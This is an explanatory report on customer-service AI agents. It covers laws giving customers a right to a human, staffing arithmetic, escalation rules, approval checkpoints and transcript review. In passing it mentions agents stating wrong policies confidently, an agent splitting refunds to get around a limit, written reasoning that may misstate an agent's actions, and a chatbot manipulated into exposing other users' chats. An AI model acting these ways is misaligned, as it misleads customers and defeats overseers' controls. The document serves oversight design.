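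Other laws also apply to particular sectors or kinds of company. Directive (EU) 2023/2673 gives consumers of financial services sold at a distance a right to human intervention when the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. California's AB 578 applies to food delivery platforms, and Spain's Law 10/2025 applies to large companies and to basic services such as energy and telecommunications.

| Law | When the customer can demand a person | Who must provide one | Status |
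|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1609, California | On request, during business hours | Businesses with revenue above $500 million, with exemptions | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Digital Fairness Act, EU | When a problem arises in an ongoing contract and other means are not effective | Traders that target consumers in the EU | Proposal |
| Directive (EU) 2023/2673 | On request before the contract, and in justified cases afterwards | Sellers of financial services at a distance that use online tools | Applies since 19 June 2026 |
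| AB 578, California | When the automated system cannot resolve the problem | Food delivery platforms | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Law 10/2025, Spain | On request | Large companies and providers of basic services | In force since December 2025, with a year to adapt |

Spain's deadline for telephone calls is much tighter than California's. Under Spain's rule, companies must answer 95% of requests for a person within three minutes. New York City proposed a rule on 20 October 2026 that would require record-keeping, among other duties.

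If a law lets customers reach a person only after the machine has failed, the company avoids paying staff to serve customers who would never have tried the machine. But the company operates the machine and may also be the one to judge whether it failed. A right to reach a person on request costs the company more, but customers can use it without proving that the machine failed.

The European proposal has stronger penalties than AB 1609. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says any breach of the Act's new digital-fairness duties would itself be an unfair practice, and the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the rules would cover traders anywhere in the world who target EU consumers. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, and the Parliament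 and the member states can still change them. A law firm writing in Legal 500's *Inside The EU’s Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026) did not expect the Act to be in force before the end of 2028.

### Three employees or four

Whether a deadline is reasonable depends partly on how many people a company needs to meet it. The invented retailer gets 28 requests for a person an hour. If each request takes an employee six minutes, that is 168 minutes of work an hour. Three employees have 180 minutes between them, which covers the total but may not be enough to meet the deadline.

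They aren't, because requests come in bunches and some calls run long. Call centres commonly estimate the resulting waits with the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang, who studied telephone traffic. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that call lengths vary widely around their average, and that nobody hangs up. The workload *a* is the average number of employees needed just to keep pace:

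a = 28 × 6 ÷ 60 = 2.8

With *c* employees, the chance that a customer has to wait is

C = X ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a).

The mean wait, counting customers who don't wait at all, is

C × 6 ÷ (c − a) minutes.

With three employees, X is 54.88 and the other terms in the bracket add up to 7.72, so C is 54.88 ÷ 62.60, or 0.877. The mean wait is 0.877 × 6 ÷ 0.2, about 26 minutes. The wait is long because the three employees together have spare capacity equal to only 0.2 of a person, so they clear any backlog slowly. A fourth employee raises the spare capacity to 1.2.

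| Employees | Customers who wait | Mean wait | Wait over 5 minutes | Wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 26 minutes | 74% | 53% |
| 4 | 43% | 2 minutes | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 19% | 31 seconds | 3% | under 0.1% |

With four employees, the retailer could let nearly every customer reach a person within the 15 minutes AB 1609 allows. The March version of the bill set a five-minute limit, which four employees would have missed for about one customer in six, so the retailer would have needed a fifth. It would need six to meet the Spanish standard.

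At an assumed $25 an hour, the fourth employee costs $9,000 over the retailer's 360 monthly opening hours, or 90 cents for each of its 10,000 requests. Adding this employee cuts the mean wait by 24 minutes. The four employees would be idle 30% of the time, which keeps the queue from building up again, although managers may see it as waste.

Larger companies need proportionally less spare staff capacity. A retailer with 280 requests an hour and 30 employees has the same ratio of work to staff as the smaller one with three, yet its mean wait is just under two minutes. Busy and quiet moments offset each other more at the larger retailer, and an employee becomes free every few seconds. This is a good reason for AB 1609 to apply only above a high revenue threshold, although revenue is a rough guide to how many customers ask for help.

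The formula overstates the longest waits because real customers give up. In the survey cited by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, only 16% of those who preferred a person said they would wait 11 minutes or more for one. Customers who give up shorten the queue, but they leave without help.

### Rigid clocks, rushed calls and cost

The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. Its April letter, *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), called the five- and ten-minute limits "nonstarters". *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, argued that the limits ignored routine swings in demand, which are a main reason for using chatbots.

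The arithmetic partly supports them. Four employees can handle 40 requests an hour, so if requests rise by half to 42, the queue grows for as long as the peak lasts. With a fifth employee, the mean wait is just under five minutes. CalChamber wrote again in June that companies might have to staff for peak demand at all times unless they could offer callbacks and appointments instead. The Act now accepts appointments, though the legislature allowed one business day rather than the 48 hours CalChamber had requested. The retailer can therefore connect urgent cases immediately and book routine ones for a quieter hour, which also largely addresses CalChamber's concern about triage.

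CalChamber's argument about rushed calls is harder to answer. It describes a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to transfer a pension. The company must confirm the death, the caller's identity and the legal authority to act, and an employee in a hurry may let a fraudster through. AB 1609 limits how long customers wait, not how long they talk, but a company can reduce waits by shortening calls. If the retailer keeps three employees and presses them to finish calls in five minutes instead of six, the mean wait falls from 26 minutes to less than five. A manager who can't hire a fourth person has a strong incentive to shorten calls this way, and employees may save the time by checking less carefully.

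The April analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed an exception for when time pressure might lead to fraud, unauthorised access or financial harm, but the enacted text has no such exception. A careful company can still protect itself by exempting identity checks from its targets for call length. It also has an hour of total waiting time for difficult cases, compared with ten minutes under the March bill.

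Some security objections concerned the telephone. CalChamber argued that companies can often verify customers more safely online, where they can upload documents, and that call recordings contain sensitive information. Internet Works, an association of online companies, made the same point and complained that free apps would face the same duties as paid services. These were fair criticisms of the March bill, but by the time the California Senate Judiciary Committee printed Internet Works' arguments in June, the bill already excluded free services and did not require companies without telephone support to start offering it.

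Internet Works also warned that the bill would discourage useful AI, because a company that offered a chatbot to a few customers would have to provide human staff for all of them. The final Act avoids this problem, perhaps by accident. Its duties apply to large businesses whether or not they use a chatbot, so a company cannot avoid them by switching its chatbot off.

CalChamber predicted that businesses would pass large new costs on to consumers, and that some might fail or lay off staff. It did not estimate the cost of the 15-minute rule. Its largest figures, dozens of call centres with hundreds or thousands of workers for each business, were for the telephone requirement that Zbur removed. For a company that already runs a staffed queue, the extra cost may be as small as the wages of the retailer's fourth employee. It would be much larger for companies that offer only chatbot support, which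 are the ones supporters most want the law to change.

Reason Foundation proposed a different legal standard, based on whether customers get their problems solved, by a person or a machine. That is closer to what customers want. But companies commonly count a customer who leaves without complaining as a success, so a prosecutor would first need a trustworthy measure of resolution. The time between asking for a person and reaching one is much easier to establish, if someone records it.

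Reason Foundation's criticism of enforcement is therefore more persuasive. It pointed out that the March bill did not require companies to log or report response times, so the Attorney General would have had to prove violations from complaints. The Act does not require these records either, and it no longer requires the complaints process. National Law Review advises retailers to make sure their vendors can track hold times and log escalations. Companies that hide their wait times have little reason to follow this advice, though well-run companies probably will.

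### The customers who never ask

A right to reach a person protects only customers who realise that something is wrong. Suppose a retailer accepts returns for 30 days, but its AI agent tells a customer that the limit is 14 days. She bought her shoes three weeks ago, so she gives up on returning them. She could reach a person within two minutes, but she has no reason to ask for one.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes this kind of failure in its own case for the bill, warning that AI systems can give confident-sounding answers that are factually wrong. Customers can easily tell when a chatbot repeats itself or misunderstands them. A more fluent AI agent gives fewer such signs, so a right designed for clumsy chatbots may protect people less as the systems improve.

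Suppose that customers can recognise 60% of the retailer's 200 serious failures a month, that three quarters of those customers ask for a person, and that the person solves 80% of their problems. Access then repairs

200 × 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 72 failures.

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate which part of the problem the law can address. A visible button and a shorter queue would raise the share of customers who ask for a person, and better-trained employees with more authority would raise the share of problems solved. Even if both shares rose to 100%, the retailer would repair only 120 failures, and the customers affected by the other 80 would leave with the wrong answer.

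Some customers who notice a failure have no interest in reporting it. Someone who receives a refund twice, for example, is unlikely to ask for a supervisor. In other cases, the person harmed is not in the conversation where the failure happens. The same committee cites researchers who showed that attackers could manipulate Lenovo's customer-service chatbot into giving them access to other people's live chats. Those customers could have reached a person within seconds and still not known that a stranger was reading their chats.

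## The view that someone must watch live and be able to step in

Suppose an agent tells a customer that she has 14 days to return her shoes, when the limit is actually 30. If she believes it, she will not ask for a person, but a supervisor who reads the message and knows the real limit can correct it before the chat ends. The main argument for live supervision is that the correction doesn't depend on the customer noticing the error and can reach her before she gives the shoes away. A supervisor also has reason to stop errors in the customer's favour, such as a refund paid twice.

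At least one company has employees vet messages before its agent receives them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes Stability Solutions, a blockchain company whose agent, Howard, answers outsiders' questions about the firm and its software. Employees remove attempts to manipulate the agent or extract trade secrets. The company expects to drop this check as the agent becomes more reliable. The check does more to protect the company than to keep visitors from getting wrong answers, and it would be very slow for a retailer with 278 new chats an hour.

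IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. A large retailer therefore needs escalation rules that specify when the software brings in a person.

### Six escalation rules

The software can check for problems at several points in the chat about the missing parcel. When a message arrives, it can check whether the customer has explicitly asked for a person. This is the simplest rule, and large companies in California will need some form of it under AB 1609. PYMNTS reports that companies can set Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, to hand over the chat when a customer asks.

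The software can also check the message for topics the retailer has forbidden the agent to discuss, such as an injury from a faulty product or a threat to sue. It has to check before the agent replies, because a sympathetic answer about an injury could read as an admission of fault.

Next the agent looks for an answer, and the software can escalate if the confidence score is low. But that score may reflect only how closely the retailer's help pages match the question. An outdated page with a 14-day limit could match the question about the shoes perfectly, so the agent would give the wrong answer with high confidence.

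If the agent then tries to pay a refund above, say, $50, a limit can block the payment until a person has looked at the case. The retailer could write this limit into the agent's instructions, but IMDA recommends fixed controls in the software for riskier actions. A payment tool that rejects anything above $50 works even when the agent ignores its instructions. The tool should also add up each customer's refunds, or the agent could get around the limit by paying $40 twice.

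Repeated failure shows only over several steps. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a second, smaller program that monitors the agent and hands the task to a person when the agent makes the same tool call with the same details more than, for example, three times. It also reacts to unusually long delays and to tasks that require judgement or involve several systems. Salesforce offers a simpler version, in which Agentforce suggests a transfer to a person after a fixed period without a resolution.

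In Xu's test of a prototype, the agent succeeded in 83.6% of 517 runs with the monitor, compared with 75.8% of 512 runs without it. Xu attributes the improvement to the monitor, but only three runs led to a handover and only one of those succeeded, so handovers can explain very little of the difference. The average monitored run also lasted about a tenth of a millisecond, which is far too short for a language model to reply or a person to help. The triggers may be sensible, but this test provides almost no evidence of how they would work with customers.

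Negative sentiment is the least direct of the six signals. Software can score a customer's words for anger or frustration, as later versions of Nubank's agent try to do. But customers tend to become angry after the agent has failed them, and a polite customer may leave with a wrong answer and show no annoyance.

### Why one keyword is a poor trigger

Suppose the retailer's software transfers every customer who types "agent". A customer who writes "the delivery agent left it with a neighbour" gets a transfer she didn't ask for. Another writes "I've already given you my address twice" and stays with the AI agent, although she has a much better reason to talk to a person.

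Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe a customer-service system that avoids this by looking at the state of the whole conversation. A language model reads each message, identifies the topic and may signal that a person is needed. It cannot make the transfer by itself. Ordinary program code, which follows fixed rules, keeps count of clarifying questions and requests for a person, and decides whether to escalate. In simplified form, the code updates its record after each message as follows:

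new state = F(old state, signal from the latest message, action the agent chose, topic)

F is the fixed procedure that adds to the counters or resets them. For example, the retailer might allow two clarifying questions on any topic. A customer says her parcel is missing, and the agent asks for her address, then asks whether a neighbour has the parcel. She says no, and the model proposes a third question. The code blocks it and transfers her to an employee, although her messages contained no angry words or request for a person.

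The record can also lose relevant history, because Wu and colleagues reset it when the topic changes so that information about one problem doesn't affect another. If a customer gives up on finding her parcel and asks for a refund, that may count as a change of topic. Her two failed attempts would then disappear from the record, although she would probably consider it all one problem.

In this design, the code decides whether to transfer the conversation, even when a customer asks for a person. That could reduce needless transfers, but it fits poorly with AB 1609, under which a customer's request is enough to require one. A retailer covered by the Act should let a clear request bypass the counters.

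There is little evidence on where to set the limits. Wu and colleagues treat them as settings to be chosen for each deployment and make no experimental claims about them. After the launch, reviewers rated 89.5% of a sample of the new system's work as accurate, compared with 79.0% for an older system that only retrieved help pages. The new system also had better search and answer selection, so this comparison does not show how much the handover rules contributed.

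### From the AI agent to an employee

When a rule triggers an escalation, the agent should first finish or cancel what it is doing, so that the employee doesn't take over a half-changed order. The software must then route the conversation to a queue whose employees have the right language, knowledge and permissions. A missing parcel may belong with the delivery team, but a refund of $150 needs someone who can authorise it. If the software chooses the wrong queue, the customer may have to wait in a second one. According to PYMNTS, the contact-centre company Genesys announced a product in September that routes each request to an AI agent, an automated workflow or an employee.

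A customer waiting for a transfer needs to know that it is under way. Xu recommends that the system also tell her the reason for it. New York City's proposed rule would require an estimated waiting time. Merchants would also have to keep records for three years of whether each automated interaction offered a transfer, whether the customer used it, and whether she then reached a person, joined a queue or got another way to reach someone.

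The employee also needs the history. Xu would transfer the full conversation, the customer's original request, any partial results and the state of the task when the agent stopped. For a support chat, the most useful parts are what the agent has already done, what it has promised, and what remains to be decided. A good handover note about the parcel might read:

- Problem: the courier's page shows delivery on Tuesday, but the customer has no parcel.
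- Identity: the customer gave the email address and postcode on the account.
- Done: the agent opened an inquiry with the courier. It has not ordered a replacement.
- Promised: the agent told the customer she would hear by Friday.
- Open question: can the retailer send a replacement before the courier replies?

The promise is easy to omit because it changes nothing in the order record. But if the employee doesn't know about Friday, she may give the customer a different date.

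*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) summarises how three companies' products pass information to the employee who takes over from an agent. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, sends the employee the conversation history and relevant variables, such as an order number. Fin lets a deployer add an AI-generated summary of what happened before the transfer. Salesforce's Agentforce keeps an email conversation in the same thread, so the employee continues below the agent's messages. A full history takes longer to read than a summary, but the employee needs it to check the summary.

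Employees using Wu and colleagues' system see the customer's question, the necessary context, the agent's attempted reply, the rules the system applied and candidate help entries from a pool of up to 50. They select the entry that would have solved the problem, and the developers use these selections to train the system. Employees therefore use the same screen to help customers and to produce training data. An employee with a customer waiting may want to see one likely answer, but the developers benefit if she compares several.

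Xu also wants the agent to give the employee a summary of its "thinking process", including why it could not continue. This could save time, but IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. If the summary includes an address check that is missing from the log, the employee should trust the log.

### Checking that the employee has understood

None of the three products that Zhu and colleagues describe checks whether the employee has understood what she received, at least according to the documentation they cite. The software can record that it delivered the conversation history, but she may have read only the last two messages.

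Zhu and colleagues propose a "tested handover" for teams that take over responsibility for AI-supported work. The receiving team explains what it is taking on, applies the relevant knowledge and identifies the questions that remain open. If the answers reveal a gap, the team gets clarification before anyone relies on the handover. The proposal rests on hypothetical cases, and they acknowledge that a team can give a successful readback without fully understanding what it is taking on.

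A support employee has no time for a full examination, but she can do a short version with the customer in a few seconds. She might begin: "The courier says your parcel arrived on Tuesday, you don't have it, and you'd like a replacement sent to your new address. Is that right?" The customer can then correct a mistake that the employee copied from the agent's summary. But the employee has to check the retailer's own records herself, because the customer may not know what is in them, such as a replacement that the agent ordered without telling the customer.

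### Takeovers, private questions and approvals

To take over a chat, the supervisor first stops the agent from replying, so that the customer doesn't receive two conflicting answers. The supervisor then reads the conversation, tells the customer that a person has joined, and finishes the chat. IMDA also describes a lighter intervention, in which a person pauses the agent, asks for a change and lets it continue. This suits a single wrong statement, such as the 14-day limit. A takeover is better when the agent has misunderstood the problem, although the supervisor may not be able to rescue the conversation by then.

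While the supervisor handles one chat, she can't properly watch the others. If she is following three chats and takes one over for six minutes, the other two have no effective supervision for that time, which is most of the length of an average chat. A colleague has to watch them, or the software has to hold the agent's riskier actions until she returns.

The agent can instead ask a supervisor a question privately while the customer stays in the chat. For example, it might ask whether the retailer can replace a parcel that the courier left with a neighbour. The supervisor answers in 15 seconds, and the agent passes the answer on. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft technical standard for people and AI agents who share work, lists "whisper" as a separate kind of event from a handoff. Call centres use the same word when a supervisor speaks to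 an employee without the caller hearing.

Letting the agent ask a supervisor privately saves a lot of time, but only when the agent recognises that it needs help. An agent that confidently states an incorrect 14-day limit won't ask. The supervisor also sees only the agent's description of the problem, so the answer may not address what the customer actually needs to know.

Some actions happen too fast for a supervisor to stop them by watching or answering questions. An agent can pay a refund in a second or two, before a supervisor has finished reading the message about it. For actions that are hard to undo, the retailer needs a human in the loop.

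IMDA suggests approval checkpoints for several kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or anything that may create legal liability;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, making payments or sending communications;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database that the agent doesn't need for its task;
- actions for which the user has set a limit of her own, such as purchases above a certain amount.

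The example of "sending communications" is hard to apply to customer service, because every reply is a communication. If the retailer took it literally, employees would have to approve every message. IMDA presumably didn't intend this for ordinary chats, and it offers the list as a set of options. The retailer could require approval only for messages that commit it to something, such as a promise of compensation, and let the agent send tracking updates by itself.

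Requiring approval only above a set amount of money keeps the number of approvals manageable. Suppose an agent proposes 8,000 refunds a month, or about 22 an hour, and each takes three minutes to check. Checking them all would take 67 minutes of work an hour, which is more than one person can do. If only one refund in 20 is above the limit, the work falls to just over three minutes an hour, and the approver can look at each case properly. However, nobody checks the other 7,600 refunds before the agent pays them.

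IMDA advises keeping each approval request short and clear, and including the risk and any other useful information. Where a simple yes or no isn't enough, the supervisor should be able to edit the agent's plan, and for high-risk actions she may have to write down a reason. If no supervisor is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default. A system that sends a refund after ten minutes unless someone blocks it would not meet this requirement.

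Approvers also get tired and begin to trust the agent too much. IMDA recommends tracking how often they reject or change an action and how long they take. A supervisor who approves 200 refunds in a row, spending four seconds on each, is probably not reading them. A low rejection rate alone is harder to interpret, since an accurate agent would produce one too.

Shahid and colleagues give an example of a refund that passes through two approvals. An agent checks the customer's order history and proposes a credit above the company's limit. A reviewer edits the message, changes the amount and records the reason as a goodwill adjustment. The new amount exceeds a second limit, so another reviewer must approve it before another agent pays the credit. The second limit checks the first reviewer, who could otherwise be more generous than the company allows. Shahid and colleagues also want systems to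 record exactly what the reviewer changed, because a company that saves only the final text cannot tell what the agent got wrong.

### Thirteen people for 37 chats

The retailer has about 37 chats open at once. Suppose a supervisor needs 20 seconds of every minute to follow a chat well enough to notice a serious error. She can then follow three, and the retailer needs

37 × 20 ÷ 60 = 12.3,

which means 13 supervisors at a time. At $25 an hour over 360 opening hours, they cost $117,000 a month. Even if they caught all 200 serious failures, each would cost the retailer $585 to catch.

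The retailer could instead have the same 13 people answer customers themselves. If each can chat with three customers at once, they could handle about 37 chats without any AI agent. On these assumptions, full live supervision saves the retailer nothing in wages. It also leaves gaps, because a supervisor who divides her time among three chats looks away from each for 40 seconds in every minute. In that time, an agent can give a wrong answer and the customer can accept it and leave.

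This is why firms watch only the chats that software flags. Suppose the software flags 5% of conversations, or about 14 an hour, and each needs four minutes of a supervisor's time. That is 56 minutes of work an hour, which seems to fit one person. But flagged chats, like requests for a person, come in bunches. The Erlang C formula gives these results:

| Arrangement | Supervisors on duty | Monthly wages | Mean wait for a flagged chat |
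|---|---|---|---|
| Watch every chat | 13 | $117,000 | Not applicable |
| Watch flagged chats with one supervisor | 1 | $9,000 | 50 minutes |
| Watch flagged chats with two supervisors | 2 | $18,000 | 65 seconds |

With one supervisor, about 80% of flagged chats would wait more than eight minutes, the average length of a conversation. The formula assumes she handles every flagged chat. If she skips those that have already ended, the queue is shorter, but the customers she skips get no live help. The second supervisor is therefore essential, even though the two would be busy less than half the time.

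Two supervisors cost less than a sixth as much as 13, but the arrangement only works if the software flags the right chats. The other 95,000 conversations a month have no live supervision, so nobody interrupts a failure that the software misses. IMDA suggests several ways to select cases automatically, including alerts for repeated failed tool calls, statistical detection of unusual behaviour, and AI agents that monitor other agents. Alerts for failed tool calls would catch an agent that repeatedly fails to open an order, but they would miss the 14-day mistake because every tool worked.

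A retailer can also manage with fewer supervisors by deciding in advance which chats to watch. It might assign live supervision to chats about orders above $500 and to those in the first week after a change in the returns policy. This takes the risk to the customer into account, whereas flagging chats for frustration gives a late birthday card the same priority as a missing laptop.

### Who pays when a person finishes the chat

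The pricing of an AI agent, like the containment rate, can affect how willing a firm is to involve people. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, charges for its agents by result. According to TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes*, the company wants customers to think of an agent as "a unit of labor".

Since 18 May 2026, Zendesk has sorted its AI agents' conversations into three tiers. If the agent helps but a person completes the resolution, the conversation is an "assisted escalation". If no person is involved, Zendesk waits 72 hours for the customer to return, and a language model then reads the conversation to judge whether the agent solved the problem. A conversation that passes is a "verified resolution", and one that fails is a "contained resolution". Only verified resolutions use up the deployer's paid allowance.

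Zendesk separately counts chats that a person finishes, but does not charge for them as resolutions. Its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) told customers that they would "continue to be billed only for Verified resolutions", although PYMNTS's report that Zendesk "no longer" charges for these chats suggests a new discount. The May announcement affected reporting more than billing.

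The change also raised the reported success rate. Zendesk's automated resolution rate used to include only verified resolutions, and now it includes contained ones too. Suppose the retailer has 60,000 verified resolutions, 30,000 contained ones and 10,000 chats that employees finish. Its rate rises from 60% to 90%, although its customers get the same service and its bill for resolutions doesn't change. Zendesk's dashboard shows the two kinds separately, so a manager can still find the 60%. But a manager who looks only at the headline rate will see a figure close to the containment rate, and every takeover lowers it.

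The billing gives Zendesk and the retailer different incentives around handovers. Zendesk earns no resolution fee from a chat that a person finishes, even if its agent has identified the customer and collected the details. It benefits when the agent keeps the conversation and passes the language model's check. The retailer avoids the fee when an employee takes over, but must pay the employee.

Suppose a verified resolution costs $1.50 and a takeover takes six minutes, or $2.50 in wages. If the agent would have solved the problem, the takeover saves the fee and costs the retailer a net $1. If the agent would have failed and the check would have detected the failure, no fee would have been due, so the takeover costs the full $2.50. The retailer therefore gets the discount on unnecessary takeovers but not on many of the necessary ones. The discount is small compared with the cost of losing a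 customer, but it doesn't help supervisors decide when to step in.

The $1.50 is a placeholder price from Zendesk's examples. Zendesk refers customers to its sales staff for actual prices, and it promises existing accounts 30 days' notice before it moves them to the new prices.

Paying by result is still better for oversight than paying for every chat the agent starts, because a retailer charged per chat would pay for both the agent and the employee whenever a person stepped in. But the seller's own software determines which results count. The language model classifies a chat from its text, so it may count one in which the agent politely gave the wrong deadline and the customer thanked it. Zendesk lets administrators see why the system assigned a conversation to a tier and trace the charges to individual tickets, so the retailer can sample the chats it paid for and compare the agent's answers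 with its own policy and order records.

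## The view that reviewing transcripts is enough for low-stakes service

Under the most permissive of the four views, a retailer handling low-stakes customer matters only needs to read a sample of finished chats, check them against its policy and records, and fix any problems it finds.

The argument for this view is that when an error is small and the retailer can reverse it later, it does little harm to any one customer, so the total harm depends mostly on how often the error recurs. Suppose the agent mistakes the courier's dispatch date for the delivery date in 3% of conversations and misleads 3,000 customers a month. A supervisor who earns $9,000 a month and follows three chats at a time sees about 8,100 conversations in that month, so she can correct at most 243 of the wrong dates. A reviewer who reads 1,000 random transcripts will find about 30 wrong dates, and the reading costs $1,667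 at four minutes per transcript and $25 an hour. Once the retailer corrects the fault, it avoids all 3,000 errors in every later month.

The supervisor could report the fault too, but she would then be doing the reviewer's job in the gaps between live chats.

Even people who rely on transcript review accept that it is not enough for every decision. Wu and colleagues, who run a financial platform's customer-service agent and use its transcripts to improve it, write that automated decisions with a high impact on users require a path to human review.

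### One wrong answer, four causes

The review cycle starts with a sample of finished conversations. Reviewers score each one against written criteria and trace every failure to its cause. Scoring only measures failures, so the retailer then corrects each cause, tests the correction, and compensates the customers who were harmed.

The choice of criteria can noticeably affect the result. Wu and colleagues' reviewers pass a reply if it gives a directly applicable answer, asks a necessary question, or takes the appropriate action. They fail a clarifying question if the help pages already contained a precise answer. A whole conversation passes only if every reply in it does. In a test of 200 conversations, one version of the system got 612 of 632 replies right (97%) but only 181 conversations (91%), so a manager could report either figure for the same performance.

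Tracing the cause is harder, because the same wrong sentence can have several. Take the agent that tells a customer she has 14 days to return her shoes, when the limit is 30:

| Cause | What the reviewer finds in the logs | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | No help page covers shoes, and the agent guessed | Write the page |
| Wrong policy | The agent correctly quoted an outdated page | Update the page |
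| Faulty tool | The order tool listed the shoes under a category with a 14-day limit | Repair the tool |
| Model error | The agent retrieved the 30-day page and wrote "14" anyway | Change the instructions, or retrain or replace the model |

A reviewer cannot tell these apart using only the transcript, and also needs to know which pages the agent retrieved and what its tools returned. Wu and colleagues' system therefore logs, for each request, the topic it identified, the rules that applied, the scores of the help entries it found, and the reason for its final choice.

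Without such a log, a company may wrongly blame the language model for bad answers. Wu and colleagues tested each step on 309 past questions for which they knew the right help entry. The search step included that entry among its 50 candidates 97% of the time, but a second program, which sorts the candidates, ranked it first only 56% of the time. The language model then read the sorted list and chose correctly in 81% of cases. Replacing the model with GPT-4o raised that figure by less than one percentage point, so buying a bigger model would have achieved almost nothing.

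Wu and colleagues retrained the sorting program instead. On 37 questions held out of training, it now ranked the right entry first for 28, up from 21. The gain for customers was smaller. The number of test conversations that passed rose from 173 to 177 out of 200, and they do not claim that this difference is statistically significant. Retraining only the model that makes the final choice, using 117 corrected examples from earlier failures, raised the number that passed from 173 to 181. Both changes together raised it to 185.

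### Testing the fix and finding the customers

A correction can break something that worked before. If the retailer tells its agent to quote the returns limit more readily, the agent may start quoting it to customers who want to exchange a faulty item. To guard against this, Wu and colleagues replayed 200 old conversations, keeping the search results fixed and changing only the instructions for the final decision. After each change, they identified which conversations had started to pass and which had started to fail. People approved each edit. Over three rounds, the share of conversations that passed rose from 79% to 83.5%.

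A team that keeps editing until the same 200 conversations pass may write instructions that work only for those conversations. Wu and colleagues therefore used a separate set of 200 conversations for the larger tests above and kept it out of the training. They used that set to help choose between versions of the sorting program, so the program's gain there may be slightly overstated. They use production logs to build a queue of cases for people to examine, never to rewrite the live system automatically, and they can undo a change that goes wrong.

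The published cycle ends when the fix goes live and has no step for customers who received the wrong answer in the meantime. In customer service, that step is often cheap. If an outdated page caused the 14-day error, the retailer can search its logs for every chat in which the agent used that page, of which the reviewers may have read only 20. It can then write to the customers, apologise, and reopen their returns for another two weeks, or offer a voucher to anyone who has already given the shoes away. Without the search, the retailer compensates only the customers whose chats happened to be sampled.

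A bill in the New York State Assembly would give companies a legal reason to do this. Shore News Network's *New York wants to hold chat bot companies liable for bad information* reports that a company could avoid liability for a chatbot's misinformation by correcting it and remedying the harm within 30 days of receiving notice. A company that reviews transcripts quarterly would struggle to meet that deadline unless it handled complaints separately.

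### Which transcripts to read

The simplest method is to draw transcripts at random. Of the retailer's 100,000 monthly conversations, 200 go seriously wrong, so a sample of 1,000 contains two of them on average. The chance that it contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.86.

In roughly one month in seven, then, the reviewers would read 1,000 transcripts and find no serious failure at all. They could not conclude that there were none. The highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with an empty sample, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

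(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives *p* = 0.003. The retailer could have up to 300 serious failures a month and still see a clean sample. (A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of transcripts.) If the reviewers find exactly two failures, the range is wider than most managers would guess, from about 24 a month to about 720.

Random samples are also slow to reveal a change. If serious failures double to 400 a month, the reviewers will find four on average instead of two. But they will find four or more in about one month in seven even if the failure rate hasn't changed, so one such month is weak evidence of an increase.

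Reviewing transcripts works well for common errors. In a review after the launch, Wu and colleagues found that 10.5% of 1,508 sampled conversations fell short. A sample of that size estimates such a rate to within about 1.5 percentage points.

To find rare failures, the retailer can choose transcripts by risk. It might pick chats in which the agent paid a large refund or refused a claim, chats about a policy that changed last week, and chats after which the customer came back within seven days. Suppose these make up 5,000 chats a month and contain half of the serious failures. Then one in 50 has a serious failure, and a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20, ten times as many as a random sample of all chats.

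However, such a sample leaves out the other 95,000 conversations, which contain the remaining 100 failures. A retailer that reads only risky chats learns more about the risks it already knew. It can instead divide the work, for example by reading 700 risky transcripts and 300 from the rest. It would expect to find 14 failures in the risky group and would usually find none in the rest. A single failure in the rest would be important, since each of those 300 transcripts represents about 317 conversations.

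The retailer could also have a language model score all 100,000 transcripts and ask people to read only the ones it flags. Suppose the model catches 80% of the serious failures and wrongly flags 2% of the sound conversations. Reviewers would then read 160 real failures and 1,996 false alarms.

| Method | Transcripts people read | Serious failures among them | Cost of reading | Cost per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
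| Random sample | 1,000 | 2 | $1,667 | $833 |
| Sample chosen by risk | 1,000 | 20 | $1,667 | $83 |
| Model scores everything, people check its failures | 2,156 | 160 | $3,593 | $22 |

The last row excludes the cost of running the model, and all three rows depend on the assumption that a reviewer recognises a serious failure when she reads one. Model scoring looks far better on these figures, but the result depends on two percentages that the retailer has to establish for itself.

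### Does the model agree with human reviewers?

People usually judge an automated grader by how often it agrees with human reviewers, but the agreement rate is nearly worthless when failures are rare. The imagined model agrees with a perfect human reviewer on 97,964 of 100,000 conversations, or about 98%, while a model that passed every conversation without reading it would agree on 99.8%.

Researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

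κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Here the observed agreement is 0.9796 and the chance agreement is 0.9765, so kappa is 0.13 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The model that passes everything scores zero, so kappa ranks the two models correctly. But 0.13 would look dismal to a manager, even though the first model finds 80 times as many failures as the random sample. It is more useful to report separately the share of failures the model catches and the share of sound conversations it wrongly fails.

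Measuring the share of failures the model catches requires many known failures, and a random sample yields about two a month. The retailer can collect more from complaints and risky chats, or write examples itself. If the model catches 40 out of 50, its true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%, which is precise enough to plan the work. The estimate is likely to be too high, because these failures may be easier to spot than the ones nobody has noticed.

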